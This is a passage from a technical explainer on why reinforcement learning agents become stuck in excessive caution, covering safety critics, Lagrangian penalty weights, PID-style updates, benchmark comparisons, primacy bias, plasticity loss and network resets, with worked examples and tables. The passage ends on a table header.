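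The steps-to-cost input leaves every action open to the agent. A stricter approach uses a safety critic, a network that estimates each action's future cost or risk, and blocks actions whose estimate is above a threshold. In *Learning to be Safe*, Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020) first trained a critic on a practice task, with a policy that could never choose a blocked action.

Blocking can make the hot stove effect worse, because the agent cannot try a safe action, even at random, if the critic wrongly rates it as dangerous.

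In *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020) deliberately made the critic overestimate risk. During training, they raised its estimates for actions that the current policy would choose and lowered them for actions already in the replay buffer. Before each step, the agent sampled up to 100 actions from its policy, looking for one with an estimated risk below the threshold. If it found none, it took the sampled action with the lowest estimate.

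The threshold ε depends on recent failures:

ε = (1 − γ)(d − f)

Here d is the largest acceptable chance of failure per episode, f is the share of episodes that failed in the previous round of training, and γ is the discount factor, a number just below 1 that makes later outcomes count for less. If f is higher than d, as it often is early in training, ε is negative. A probability of failure cannot be negative, so no action qualifies if its risk is estimated accurately. Even after a round without failures, the threshold is very strict. With d = 0.03 and a typical γ of 0.99, an action qualifies only if its estimated risk is at most 0.0003.

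This rule makes the agent most cautious just after it has failed often, but it did not cause lock-in in the simulated tasks that Bharadhwaj and colleagues tested. Their agents failed much less than agents trained with earlier methods and earned similar or higher rewards. A stricter limit slowed learning. The agents probably kept learning partly because the method never stops them from acting. When every sampled action looks too risky, the agent still takes one and learns from the result.

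The tasks also gave some agents a good start, such as the four-legged robot, which began with a policy that could already keep it standing. Bharadhwaj and colleagues warn that their method will fail on tasks that are hard to solve unless designers add further assumptions, and they suggest starting with easier tasks. When Mani and colleagues ran the same method on two navigation tasks, it kept costs down but performed poorly. Adding the steps-to-cost input improved it.

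Some critics underestimate costs instead of overestimating them. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (2026) attributes violations during training mainly to cost estimates that are too low, and corrects these estimates by adding an extra cost based on a memory of past experience. Both errors can occur in the same run. An agent that looks for high reward at low estimated cost will tend to find the actions whose cost its critic underestimates, while the overestimates remain.

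### An attempt to make critics less cautious

*Safe But Not Sorry* (Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues, 2025) argues that conservative critics can rate whole regions as dangerous, including safe places the agent has rarely visited. The estimated costs then barely vary from place to place, so they don't show the agent which way is safer. When the penalty weight is also high, the critic may rate almost every action as unsafe, and learning stalls.

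The Uncertain Safety Critic overestimates cost mainly where its predictions are uncertain. It measures uncertainty by how strongly an example affects the critic's parameters, and doubles the weight of the overestimation term when the predicted cost is above average. It then revises its most uncertain estimates using nearby examples with low uncertainty, giving closer ones more weight. If a safe example with cost 0 is at distance 1 and an example with cost 0.2 is at distance 3, the new target is 0.75 × 0 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.05.

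This can reduce an overestimate without sending the agent into the uncertain region. But the new target is a guess, and the estimate for a small hazard surrounded by safe examples could be too low.

In the hardest of the navigation tasks, a simulated car had to press the correct button among fourteen hazards, three of which were wrong buttons. The cost limit was 5. Bethell and colleagues ran the trained agents ten times each:

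| Agent | Reward | Cost | Runs in which it pressed the correct button |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety mechanism | 9.09 ± 2.69 | 31.3 ± 24.6 | 100% |
| Ordinary safety critic | 0.11 ± 0.17 | 0 | 0% |
| Conservative safety critic | 6.33 ± 2.95 | 14.1 ± 17.4 | 80% |
| Uncertain Safety Critic | 8.51 ± 4.79 | 13.6 ± 13.7 | 100% |

The car with the ordinary critic earned almost nothing and had no violations, much like the motionless hand. It was more cautious than the car whose critic overestimated risk on purpose, so deliberate overestimation cannot be the only cause of this caution. It was also the only car that kept its average cost within the limit. With the Uncertain Safety Critic, the car could press the button again, but its cost was almost three times the limit, so these results don't show that a better policy existed within the limit.

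An easier version with fewer hazards gives some evidence that one can exist. In that version, the car with the ordinary critic pressed the correct button in five of ten runs, with no cost in any of them. The Uncertain Safety Critic succeeded in all ten, but its average cost was 15.9, compared with 7.9 for the conservative critic.

In a shorter conference version, Bethell and colleagues (2026) report that the new critic reduces violations by about 40%. That figure compares the new critic's average cost during training on the easier button task with that of an agent that has no safety mechanism. The conservative critic's cost was slightly lower than the new critic's, at 5.57 compared with 6.01.

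The new critic produces a more accurate map of danger. In a task where a car drives to a goal among twenty hazards, Bethell and colleagues compared the slopes of each critic's cost map with those of the true map. The mean squared error was 0.58 for the ordinary critic, 1.95 for the conservative one and 0.10 for the new one. But the car reached the goal in every test run with each of the three critics, so the comparison does not show that a flat map made the car with the ordinary critic give up on the buttons.

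## Constraint methods whose penalty weight climbs after early violations

Lagrangian training, a simpler and very common alternative to CPO, enforces a cost limit by adjusting the penalty weight λ. After each round of training, it compares the agent's average cost with the limit d and updates the weight:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(cost − d))

The learning rate η sets how far λ, the Lagrange multiplier, moves in each update. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes λ as a learned penalty for breaking the limit. Because each update adds to the last, λ is a running total of past violations, and early failures can keep it high after the agent has stopped failing.

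### How long an early rise lasts

Suppose each episode offers 100 attempts at a task. A success earns 1 point and a failure adds 1 to the cost. The cost limit is d = 10, the learning rate is η = 0.01, and the penalty weight λ starts at 0. A beginner that makes every attempt and fails half of them has a cost of 50, so λ rises by 0.01 × (50 − 10) = 0.4 per update. After 100 such updates, λ is 40.

If the agent then stops trying, its cost drops to zero, but λ falls by only 0.01 × 10 = 0.1 per update, so undoing the rise takes 400 updates. The cost can exceed the limit d by a lot but can never be more than d below it. Each update at a cost of 50 therefore takes (50 − d)/d updates at zero cost to undo, which is 4 updates here and 49 with a limit of 1. Recovery takes even longer if the agent keeps acting just inside the limit. At a cost of 9, λ falls by 0.01 per update and needs 4,000 updates to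 reach zero.

At λ = 40, acting is worthwhile only if the agent's success rate is above 40/41, or 97.6%. For an agent with a 90% success rate, acting would be worthwhile again once λ fell below 9, after 310 updates. The beginner succeeds only half the time, so it has to wait until λ falls below 1, after 390 updates, and its success rate doesn't improve while it waits.

The example assumes that the agent behaves the same way for 100 updates, although its attempts stop being worthwhile after the third, when λ passes 1. How far λ overshoots depends on how slowly the policy responds. In *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) point out that proofs of convergence for this kind of training rely on λ changing more slowly than the policy. An agent may therefore break the limit many times before the penalty takes full effect.

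The arithmetic predicts how long the penalty lasts, but not whether the agent will try again after it ends. If the agent now makes only one attempt in every 10,000 opportunities, it would try the task once in 100 episodes even with λ at zero, and one success would hardly change its policy. So when d is above zero, a high weight can explain long inaction, but permanent inaction needs another cause, such as a lack of data or the weak gradient that Che and colleagues analysed.

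The agent's value estimates can also reflect an old penalty weight after λ has fallen. This may happen in some earlier methods, which train one network to predict reward and penalty combined. Stooke and colleagues use separate networks for reward and cost because λ can change quickly.

### Does a falling weight free the agent?

*CSPO* (Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon, 2026) describes how the delay in adjusting the penalty weight λ makes training oscillate. The agent behaves unsafely while λ is small and too cautiously once λ has grown. In an example from Stooke and colleagues, the cost and λ rose and fell throughout training, with λ about a quarter of a cycle behind the cost.

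This looks like the opposite of lock-in, because the agent gets another chance each time its penalty falls. The update rule supports this view. If λ returns to its starting value without reaching zero on the way, the amounts by which the cost was above and below d must have cancelled out. The agent's average cost over the cycle was therefore exactly d, which is impossible for an agent that does nothing. In the example above, a beginner that fails half its attempts would average 20 attempts per episode and keep practising.

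In two studies, the penalty weight λ also fell after an early peak. In *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the average λ peaked within three episodes in navigation and speed-limit tasks, and around the tenth episode in a simpler task, then declined slowly. *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (2025) reports that λ rose above 1 early in robot training and later settled around 0.3. That constraint governed how closely the robot had to follow human behaviour, so the result is only indirect evidence about penalties for failure.

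Designers can use the same rule to diagnose an inactive agent. The agent's cost is zero, so λ eventually falls to zero and stays there. If the agent still does nothing then, the current penalty weight is no longer the reason.

Belouadah and colleagues tested something close to this situation by training agents with different starting values of λ. With their own method, CSPO, agents that started between 0.001 and 0.05 ended up with similar rewards. Those that started at 0.1 were cautious early on, earned less reward, and persistently left part of their cost allowance unused. PPO-Lag, the Lagrangian version of the widely used policy-gradient method PPO, was even more sensitive to the starting value, and high values often made it too cautious.

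The better runs show that a similar agent could learn a better policy, so this caution meets the first two tests for lock-in. But the designers chose the high starting weight, so early failures did not cause it. The weight alone also poorly explains why the caution lasted, because at the learning rate of 0.035 that Belouadah and colleagues list, a single update at 3 units below the limit would take λ from 0.1 to zero. What the policy learned in its first few updates may have mattered more.

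### A limit of zero

When the cost limit d is 0, cost − d is never negative, so the penalty weight λ can never fall. *Solving Multi-Agent Safe Optimal Control with Distributed Epigraph Form MARL* (2025) derives the result that λ "continuously increases and never decreases". According to *Solving Stabilize-Avoid Optimal Control via Epigraph Form and Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023), the resulting instability gets worse as training continues.

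A high λ does not penalize a policy that never violates the constraint. But a learner usually has to go through policies that do violate it before finding one that doesn't, and each violation increases the penalty for the next.

In *Conservative and Adaptive Penalty for Model-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Ma, Bastani and colleagues (2021) set a constraint limit of zero wheel skids for a simulated racing car that saw the track from above. The car trained with PPO-Lag ended up standing still. After 200,000 steps, or 200 episodes, its return was −3.2 and it had skidded in about 101 episodes. Both figures were the same after a million steps, so the car had neither skidded nor improved its return in the other 800 episodes.

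This is the clearest case of a Lagrangian agent that fails often, stops acting and does not start again. Under the update rule, λ would have stayed at its peak throughout those 800 episodes. Two other methods learned to drive, with returns of 23.4 and 21.7, but their cars still skidded occasionally. No car that drove well met the limit of zero, so the study doesn't show that a better policy existed within that limit. One probably did, since a car can usually avoid skidding by driving slowly. Resetting λ to zero after 200,000 steps would have shown whether the weight or the policy was keeping the car still.

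### Penalties that are too high from the start

Ma and colleagues' method, CAP, learns a model of its surroundings and plans inside it. The model can be wrong, so CAP adds κ times the model's uncertainty to each predicted cost. It adjusts κ the way Lagrangian training adjusts λ. For comparison, they trained agents with κ fixed. The table shows the results after 100 episodes for a simulated two-legged runner with a speed limit of 152.

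| κ | Return | Average cost (limit 152) | Episodes over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,588.0 | 198.1 | 80.0 |
| 0.1 | 1,774.4 | 179.9 | 70.0 |
| 1 | 1,092.9 | 111.5 | 0 |
| 10 | −36.5 | 5.4 | 0 |
| Adjusted during training | 1,456.3 | 144.3 | 1.7 |

At κ = 10 the runner barely moved, and it earned less than an agent that acted at random (−29.3). It learned nothing useful, although the adjusted version shows that a good policy existed within the limit. As with the high starting λ, the designers set the penalty too high, and early failures did not raise it.

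In the racing task, κ cannot fall either, because the limit is zero, but CAP's car still learned to drive. One likely reason is that κ multiplies the model's uncertainty, which shrinks as the model gets more data from the track, so the total penalty can fall while κ rises. The agent can also use its model to predict an action's result without trying it on the track.

Weights & Biases' *Tuning Safety Penalties in Reinforcement Learning* tested a range of fixed penalties in SafeLife, a set of grid puzzles where agents must avoid disturbing patterns of living cells. (*Position* (2025), which argues for constraints over fixed penalties, treats a fixed penalty as Lagrangian training with a learning rate of zero.) When the task was to remove certain patterns, small penalties made little difference. Above about 0.35, performance dropped quickly and side effects soon fell almost to zero. No intermediate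 penalty worked well, because the agents became safer only after their performance had fallen.

When the task was to create patterns, every trained agent scored worse than one that did nothing. The score was up to 75 points for reward plus up to 25 for finishing quickly, minus 200 times the side effects. In a third task, finding the exit, the agents did not learn to avoid fragile patterns under any penalty.

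If the penalty weight λ changes during training, a sharp drop like the one at 0.35 would be a problem, since a small rise in λ could make an active agent stop. But these sweeps trained a separate agent at each penalty, so they don't show whether an agent that had stopped would start again if the penalty came back down.

### Making the weight respond faster

Designers can start with a lenient limit and tighten it later, but several methods keep the limit fixed and change how λ responds to violations. Stooke and colleagues borrowed theirs from PID control, which engineers use in devices such as thermostats. It calculates λ from three terms:

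- **The integral term** adds up past violations, as ordinary Lagrangian training does.
- **The proportional term** depends only on how far the current cost is above or below the limit.
- **The derivative term** responds to increases in cost, so it can raise λ before the agent breaks the limit. It ignores decreases.

Without the derivative term, the calculation at each update is:

I ← max(0, I + cost − d)

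λ = max(0, K_P(cost − d) + K_I × I)

CSPO leaves the ordinary update in place and adds a temporary penalty while the agent is over the limit. It measures how steeply the cost changes with the policy's parameters, and applies the following weight to the cost:

λ + α × max(0, cost − d) / (steepness)²

The extra penalty is smaller where the cost changes steeply, because a small correction is enough there and a large one could overshoot. The constant α, between 0 and 1, sets how strong the correction is. The extra penalty disappears once the agent is back within the limit.

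The table shows both methods applied to the earlier example, in which the cost stays at 50 for 100 updates and then drops to zero. It uses K_P = 1 and K_I = 0.01, as in one of Stooke and colleagues' experiments. For CSPO, it uses α = 0.3, the value from the navigation tasks, and a steepness of 1.

| | Ordinary update | Proportional and integral terms | CSPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight after 1 update | 0.4 | 40.4 | 12.4 |
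| Weight after 100 updates | 40 | 80 | 52 |
| Weight after 1 update at zero cost | 39.9 | 29.9 | 39.9 |
| Updates at zero cost until the weight reaches zero | 400 | 300 | 400 |

Both methods penalize an inexperienced agent far more heavily at first, but they can still shorten the period of caution if the early pressure ends the violations sooner. If the cost stays at 50 for only 10 updates, the ordinary weight reaches 4 and then takes 40 updates to return to zero. With the proportional term, λ drops to zero on the first update without failures. CSPO's extra penalty also disappears on that update, but the accumulated part still takes 40 updates to reach zero.

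Stooke and colleagues tested their method on simulated robots. Raising the ordinary learning rate removed the oscillations but also lowered the return, because the penalty weight λ jumped between extremes. They scale the policy update so that reward's share is 1/(1 + λ), or only 2.4% at λ = 40. An agent therefore learns little about its task while λ is high. Adding the proportional term kept λ steadier, and the robots earned high returns with fewer violations.

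Other researchers have had mixed results with PID control. *Saute RL* (2022) reports no significant difference from ordinary Lagrangian training, even after considerable tuning. In tests by Belouadah and colleagues, the PID agent earned 6.4 on a task in which a simple robot moves to a series of goals, compared with 21.8 for PPO-Lag and 23.8 for CSPO. Its average cost was 25.1 against a limit of 25, so it was moving around and hitting hazards. On the two-legged runner, it earned more than PPO-Lag or CSPO.

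CSPO brought the cost back within the limit faster than PPO-Lag or PID control. In the goal task, violations lasted an average of 3.1 epochs (rounds of training) with CSPO, 7.1 with PPO-Lag and 6.5 with PID control. For a simulated four-legged robot, the averages were 5.2, 14.0 and 8.9. Belouadah and colleagues did not measure how quickly an agent becomes active again after being too cautious.

A cap on λ limits that delay. In the worked example, a cap of 10 would cut the wait from 400 updates to 100. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* sets the cap at the largest tested weight at which the agent still earns more than 75% of its return without a penalty. The caps ranged from 1 to 30, so a designer would have to find the right one for each task.

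*Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) uses a controller that includes the ordinary and PID updates as special cases. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a network to set a different λ for each situation. According to the paper, such a network can penalize safe places near hazards too heavily, much as value estimates did on the island.

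### How current methods compare

In *CRAX*, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) compared seven safe training methods and ordinary PPO on eight simulated robot tasks, each at three levels of difficulty. They trained every agent for 500 million steps, repeated each run with ten random seeds, and set the cost limit at 25. The last column shows how often each method earned the highest reward among the methods that met the cost limit.

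| Method | How it treats cost | Share of the 24 settings within the limit | Highest safe reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Ignores it | 12% | 2 |
| PPOCost | Subtracts it with a fixed weight | 50% | 1 |
| PPOLag | Ordinary Lagrangian update | 96% | 2 |
| PPOPID | PID control of λ | 79% | 1 |
| PPOSauté | Shows the agent its remaining allowance | 25% | 1 |
| P3O | Raises or lowers the weight by a fixed percentage | 71% | 8 |
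| FOCOPS | Adjusts the weight and restricts policy changes | 83% | 6 |
| CRPO | Switches between raising reward and reducing cost | 58% | 3 |

PPOLag was the safest method but rarely earned the highest reward. Some differences in the safety column look larger than they are, because a cost of 25.2 counts as a failure. PPOPID often exceeded the limit by only about one unit, and at the easiest level it violated the limit less than PPOLag during training.

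P3O won most often, and its rule for changing its penalty weight avoids the slow recovery in the worked example. In CRAX, the weight grows by 10% after a violation and shrinks by 10% otherwise. Whatever the limit is, the weight takes about 90 updates to climb from its starting value to its cap and about 81 to return. Tomilin and colleagues did not test whether this rule explains P3O's success. On almost every task at the easiest level, P3O also broke the limit more during training than the other methods they compared.

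PPOLag's low reward in one CRAX task probably came from some part of its training other than a high penalty weight, although the result looks like lock-in. At the easiest level of the task, in which a humanoid robot moves forward under a low ceiling, PPOLag got a reward of only 2,793, with a cost of 6.4. Ordinary PPO got 5,230 with a cost of 20.2, which was within the limit. SACLag, another Lagrangian method, which learns from a replay buffer, got 4,988. Tomilin and colleagues report that no method exceeded the limit in this task at any point in training, so little or nothing would have raised λ from its starting value of zero.

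One task requires a six-legged robot to walk while keeping four feet off the ground. At its hardest level, the Lagrangian agents earned about zero reward, and their constraint costs were below 2, far under the limit. The agents may have been locked into excessive caution, but the task may also have been too hard, since no method earned more than 0.1 while staying within the limit.

How much the agents explored affected their reward more than how λ changed. Tomilin and colleagues varied PPOLag's entropy bonus, a small reward for keeping actions varied, in a task where a robot pushes a block past hazards. The agent earned a reward of 4.7 with no bonus, 25.3 with the default, and 70.1 with four times the default, while its cost stayed close to 25 throughout. In separate, longer runs, the reward stayed between 23.7 and 39.4 when λ's learning rate was changed tenfold.

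## An agent overtrained on its first hundred steps, and what resets repair

Mani and colleagues trace their agents' caution partly to primacy bias, overfitting to early experience that damages later learning. *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2022) introduced the idea and showed that an agent can train so heavily on its first few steps that it learns little from the next million. The robots in that paper earned reward for moving well and paid no penalty for failing, so the experiments are evidence that early training can do lasting damage, but not that it causes caution.

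### A million new steps that did not help

The first experiment used a simulated four-legged robot that earns reward for running. It learned through soft actor-critic (SAC), in which one network, the actor, chooses actions and another, the critic, estimates their value. Both learn from a replay buffer, normally with one update per step. Nikishin and colleagues let the robot take 100 steps, then updated its networks 100,000 times on that data before resuming normal training. Almost a million steps later, the robot had still not recovered. A penalty on large network weights, a standard remedy for overfitting, did not help at any of the eleven strengths they tried.

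Nobody would deliberately train an agent this way, but ordinary training also favours early data. Suppose the buffer gains one record per step and the agent samples from it evenly. The agent replays early records more often because they are available for longer and at first share the buffer with few others. Over T steps, the expected number of replays of the record from step i is roughly proportional to ln(T/i). In a run of a million steps, the agent replays the record from step 100 about 13 times as often as the one from step 500,000. The extra updates in the experiment replayed each early record about a hundred times as often as a whole ordinary run would.

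The second experiment tested whether a failing agent had collected bad data. Nikishin and colleagues trained SAC with nine updates per step, which made it perform poorly. They then gave the failing agent's replay buffer to a new agent with the same settings. The new agent's return rose quickly and approached the best possible on the task.

The new agent also collected its own data, so the old buffer might not have been enough by itself. But the buffer clearly made a difference, because the failing agent had also started with a fresh network and the same number of updates, and lacked only a full buffer. Nikishin and colleagues conclude that the failing agent had adequate data but could not learn from it. A learner that drops a risky option after bad luck has the opposite problem, because it learns well from its data but collects too little.

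The two problems can reinforce each other, because an agent that cannot learn keeps behaving badly and collects worse data. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) applies the same idea to language models, with pre-training as the early experience. It argues that examples rare in pre-training remain underexplored during reinforcement learning.

### Overfitting, or value estimates that run away?

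Hussing, Voelcker and Gilitschenski (2024), in *Dissecting Deep RL with High Update Ratios*, question whether overfitting is the main problem. They found that early in training, the critic's value estimates diverged to values far from any return the agent could earn.

This can happen because the critic learns partly from its own estimates. Early in training, the agent has not tried most actions, so it has no data to correct estimates that are too high. The actor learns to choose actions with high estimates, the critic adds those estimates to its targets, and the error grows with every update. Hussing and colleagues limited the size of the network's internal features by normalizing them. Agents could then learn with many updates per step and no resets, even on difficult tasks with a simulated dog.

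Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, tracked both problems in SAC agents whose sensors or actions were noisy. They measured plasticity, a network's ability to learn something new, by shifting the critic's current predictions by random amounts and training it to match the shifted values for a fixed number of steps:

plasticity = (error before training − error after training) / error before training

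If the error falls from 0.5 to 0.1, plasticity is 0.8.

Plasticity fell most very early in training. Under strong sensor noise, the four-legged robot's value estimates also diverged, and its training did not recover. Noise harmed a humanoid robot's learning too, but its value estimates did not diverge, so divergence explains only some of the failures. Low plasticity doesn't always mean poor performance. On the easiest task, which used a two-legged runner, agents that kept more plasticity scored slightly worse.

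Divergence of this kind makes an agent value actions too highly, whereas the island agent's values were too low everywhere. If an agent has stopped acting and its estimates are uniformly low, such divergence is an unlikely cause.

### What changes inside the network

Plasticity loss is a network's declining ability to learn from new data as training goes on. Researchers have proposed several explanations, and three of them are common:

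- **Inactive units.** Many networks use units that output zero unless their input exceeds a threshold. A unit that stays below its threshold on every input contributes nothing and receives no gradient, so updates to its own weights cannot bring it back.
- **Growing weights.** In a network with normalization layers, doubling all the weights leaves the output unchanged but halves the gradient. *SingularClip* (2026) describes how weights tend to grow during training, so the same learning rate has less and less effect.
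- **Loss of feature rank.** Feature rank counts the independent signals in a layer's output. If a hundred units always rise and fall together, the rank is 1, and the layers after them have very little to work with.

Recent studies have found exceptions to all three. *Load Balancing Neurons* (Robine, Höftmann and Harmeling, 2026) measured them in image classifiers trained on changing tasks. When the number of image classes kept growing, the networks with the most inactive units had the smallest weights, the reverse of what the weight explanation predicts. Inactive units receive no gradient, but weight decay, a standard part of training, keeps shrinking their weights. Feature rank separated better methods from worse ones on one benchmark but not on the other.

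Resetting inactive units did not reliably reduce their number. In the growing-classes test, a network using one such reset method ended with 62% of its units inactive, compared with 50% in a network with no remedy. *Measure gradients, not activations! Enhancing neuronal activity in deep reinforcement learning* (2025) points out that the method also misses units in some newer network designs that can still produce output after losing their ability to learn. The paper proposes checking each unit's gradient instead.

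Feature rank can also mislead in reinforcement learning. *PRIME* (2026) trained groups of drones to provide emergency communications. With a standard method, 40–45% of the network's units became inactive, compared with about 10–18% with the paper's own method, which uses periodic resets. The standard network still had a higher feature rank (9–10, compared with 7), but its policy was no better. The paper suggests that noise from inactive units inflated its rank.

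Network design affects these symptoms too. According to *Network Sparsity Unlocks the Scaling Potential of Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), large, fully connected networks developed more inactive units and much smaller gradients late in training, while large networks with many connections removed mostly avoided both problems. Robine and colleagues controlled activity directly by nudging each unit's threshold after every batch so that the unit was active on about half its inputs. An agent trained this way had the best score in four of six Atari games and tied for the best in the other two.

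Wu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *The Rank and Gradient Lost in Non-Stationarity*, offer a mathematical explanation based on the replay buffer. After k episodes, the newest one makes up only 1/k of the data. If the network already fits the older data, the gradient at the start of the next round of training is:

gradient = (1/k) × gradient from the newest episode + effect of changes in the agent's own value targets

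The second term disappears at the last step of an episode, where there is no later value to estimate. At that step, the thousandth episode contributes a thousandth of the gradient it would produce alone. Wu and colleagues compensate by replaying recent records more often, giving each record a weight that starts at 1 and falls steadily with age to a fixed minimum. This method improved learning in several kinds of agents without resetting anything.

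Weighting recent experience more heavily could help or hurt a cautious agent. If the agent has recently started to succeed, its successes would count for more and its old failures for less. But if it has been standing still for a long time, its recent records contain almost nothing else, and what little it has learned about acting would count for even less.

Maheshwari, Raisbeck and da Silva (2026) write in *AltNet* that the precise cause of plasticity loss remains unknown. Following earlier work, they judge whether a network is still plastic by its performance. This measure makes sense for a robot that is trying to run, but it cannot identify plasticity loss in an agent that has stopped acting. Such an agent earns little reward whether its network has lost the ability to learn or is responding correctly to the data it has.

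### How a reset works and what it gains

A reset reinitializes part or all of the network without requiring designers to know exactly what went wrong inside it. Nikishin and colleagues used this procedure:

1. Train the agent normally for a fixed number of steps.
2. Replace the weights in the last few layers, or in the whole network, with new random values. Clear the optimizer's running averages for those weights as well, although this makes almost no difference.
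3. Keep the replay buffer.
4. Resume normal training immediately, and repeat the reset at regular intervals.

They tested resets on three methods. For SAC, which learns directly from a robot's joint positions and speeds, they reset all the networks every 200,000 steps. For DrQ, which learns from camera images, they reset the last three of its seven layers at the same interval. For SPR, which plays Atari games, they reset only the final layer, every 20,000 steps.

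The table shows interquartile means, which are averages of the middle half of the results. SPR's scores are scaled so that 0 is random play and 1 is human performance.

| Method | Without resets (95% interval) | With resets (95% interval) | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 501 (389–609) | 656 (549–753) | 31% |
| DrQ | 569 (475–662) | 762 (704–815) | 34% |
| SPR | 0.380 (0.36–0.39) | 0.478 (0.46–0.51) | 26% |

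The evidence is stronger for DrQ and SPR than for SAC, whose intervals overlap. The table also compares each method at its best settings, which differ with and without resets. SAC did best at one update per step without resets and at nine with them, so its best result with resets required more computation, although the resets themselves added almost none.

The benefit depends heavily on how often the agent updates its networks. These are SAC's scores when only the number of updates changes:

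| Updates per step | Without resets | With resets |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 401 |
| 9 | 459 | 628 |
| 32 | 301 | 651 |
| 128 | 149 | 584 |
| 256 | 39 | 520 |

At one update per step, the agent scored lower with resets, though the intervals overlap. At 32 updates per step, resets more than doubled its score. This pattern fits the primacy-bias explanation, because more updates per step mean more training on the first few records, so resets may not help an agent that was never overtrained.

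Keeping the buffer is essential. When Nikishin and colleagues also emptied DrQ's buffer at each reset, the agent had to learn almost from scratch. With a full buffer, a fresh network can immediately train on hundreds of thousands of varied records, so it avoids another period of training on only a few. On one easy running task, SAC returned to its previous performance within a few thousand steps of each reset.

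Another test ruled out unlucky starting weights as the cause. When Nikishin and colleagues reset DrQ to the random weights it had at the start of training, it did about as well as when they reset it to new ones. The same starting network could therefore learn well if it started with more data.

How much of the network to reset depends on the task. Resetting all of SPR's network clearly hurt performance, perhaps because SPR has to learn useful features from the screen before it can estimate the value of actions. The first reset usually helps most, but some tasks need several. Nikishin and colleagues recommend three to ten resets over a training run.

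### Resetting an agent that pays for its failures

In the robot tasks, agents lost only some reward during the temporary drop in performance after a reset. When failures carry penalties, the same drop can mean many more failures. Mani and colleagues saw this increase when they reset a DQN agent, the type they used on the island, and its performance did not improve significantly.

The additional failures occur because a reset erases what the network has learned about danger, and the fresh network starts acting immediately. The buffer still holds records of earlier falls, but until the network has had time to learn from them, it behaves much like an untrained one.

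One possible reason performance did not improve is that resets may not work well with DQN. Kim, Shin and colleagues (2023) report in *Sample-Efficient and Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning via Reset Deep Ensemble Agents* that ordinary resets are ineffective for some methods, including DQN, and need many updates per step to work well.

A fresh network may also spread the penalty to safe squares, as the old one did, unless it is given the distance to the water. Mani and colleagues' result therefore neither supports nor rules out the idea that a damaged network kept the agent pacing.

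In Lagrangian training, resetting the network does not reset the penalty weight λ, which is separate. If λ is 40 at the reset, an agent that then succeeds half the time loses an average of 19.5 points per attempt and will probably learn to stop again. Resetting λ too would give the agent time to practise, but it would also remove the pressure to avoid failures when they are most frequent.

### Keeping a trained network in control

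Kim and colleagues reduced the drop by training several agents and resetting them one at a time. Most of their experiments used two. Both agents learn from the same buffer and each suggests an action. The value network that has gone longest without a reset then rates the suggestions, and an action with a higher rating has a higher chance of selection:

chance of choosing an action ∝ exp(β × its rating / the highest rating)

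With β = 50, suppose the older network rates its own suggestion at 100 and the fresh agent's at 90. The fresh agent then controls the robot only 0.7% of the time. Its share grows as its suggestions improve. (The formula as printed divides by β instead of multiplying, which must be a slip, since Kim and colleagues also tested β = 0.)

For tasks with a cost limit, they mixed these probabilities with a second set that favours actions with low expected cost. They tested this on three Safety Gym navigation tasks, and built on a version of SAC that limits the average cost of the worst outcomes rather than of all outcomes.

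Ordinary resets slightly improved the return but greatly increased the cost during training. The two-agent version had a higher return than ordinary resets and a much lower cost during training. This is the most direct evidence that resets can be compatible with safe training. It doesn't show that resets help an agent locked into excessive caution, because Kim and colleagues did not test whether the original agents were too cautious.

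The method also helped with exploration. In a task where the agent must find a goal in one of four rooms, neither DQN nor DQN with ordinary resets learned to reach it, but the version with several agents did. Removing the resets from that version made it much worse, so having several agents was not enough on its own. A fresh agent can try new behaviour while a trained one keeps the skills that a single agent would have to relearn after a reset.

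A fresh network still acts occasionally under this method. AltNet, by Maheshwari and colleagues, lets a fresh network act only after it has had time to train. One network acts while a second learns from the shared buffer. At fixed intervals, the second takes over and AltNet resets the first, which then learns passively until its next turn. With one update per step, a fresh network trains for 100,000 steps before it acts.

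Maheshwari and colleagues compared the methods on four simulated robot tasks by average return over all of training. This measure includes the drops after each reset as well as the final performance.

| Method | One update per step | Four updates per step |
|---|---|---|
| SAC | 430 | 409 |
| SAC with ordinary resets | 467 | 565 |
| Kim and colleagues' method | 510 | 585 |
| AltNet | 543 | 617 |

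AltNet's lead over Kim and colleagues' method is less certain than its lead over SAC. The 95% intervals of the two reset methods overlap in six of the eight combinations of task and update rate. AltNet was clearly ahead only on a task in which a simulated cheetah runs.

AltNet did about as well when its two networks together were only as large as SAC's one, so its gains did not come from a larger network. It did worse when Maheshwari and colleagues cut the buffer from a million records to 400,000, and also when they stopped the resets partway through training.

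AltNet also worked without a long-term buffer. On a task with a four-legged robot, it earned nearly twice as much reward as PPO, while the performance of PPO with ordinary resets collapsed after each reset. AltNet's passive network learned from the active network's latest experience, so it was already partly trained when it took over.

None of these AltNet tasks had a cost limit. The method might prevent the burst of failures that Mani and colleagues saw, but if the active agent is locked into caution, the passive network gets new data only from an agent that does almost nothing. Unless the buffer holds useful earlier records, both networks may end up equally cautious.

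### Testing whether the network or the data is at fault

The experiment in which a new agent received a failing agent's buffer suggests a diagnostic for excessive caution. Designers can save the cautious agent's buffer, train a fresh network on it with the same rewards and penalties, and then test what it has learned. The fresh network should not act in the environment during training, because it could then collect the missing data itself, and a good result would not show that the old buffer was sufficient.

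When an agent fails to learn, it helps to first check its replay buffer for rewards. One DrQ agent that had to swing up a pole and balance it earned almost nothing and made no progress, yet Nikishin and colleagues found from its buffer that it had reached the goal in about 2% of its attempts. An agent with resets learned a near-optimal policy on the same task. The failing agent's main problem was therefore learning from the rewards it found.

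| Useful records in the buffer | Result with a fresh network | Most likely problem | What a reset would probably do |
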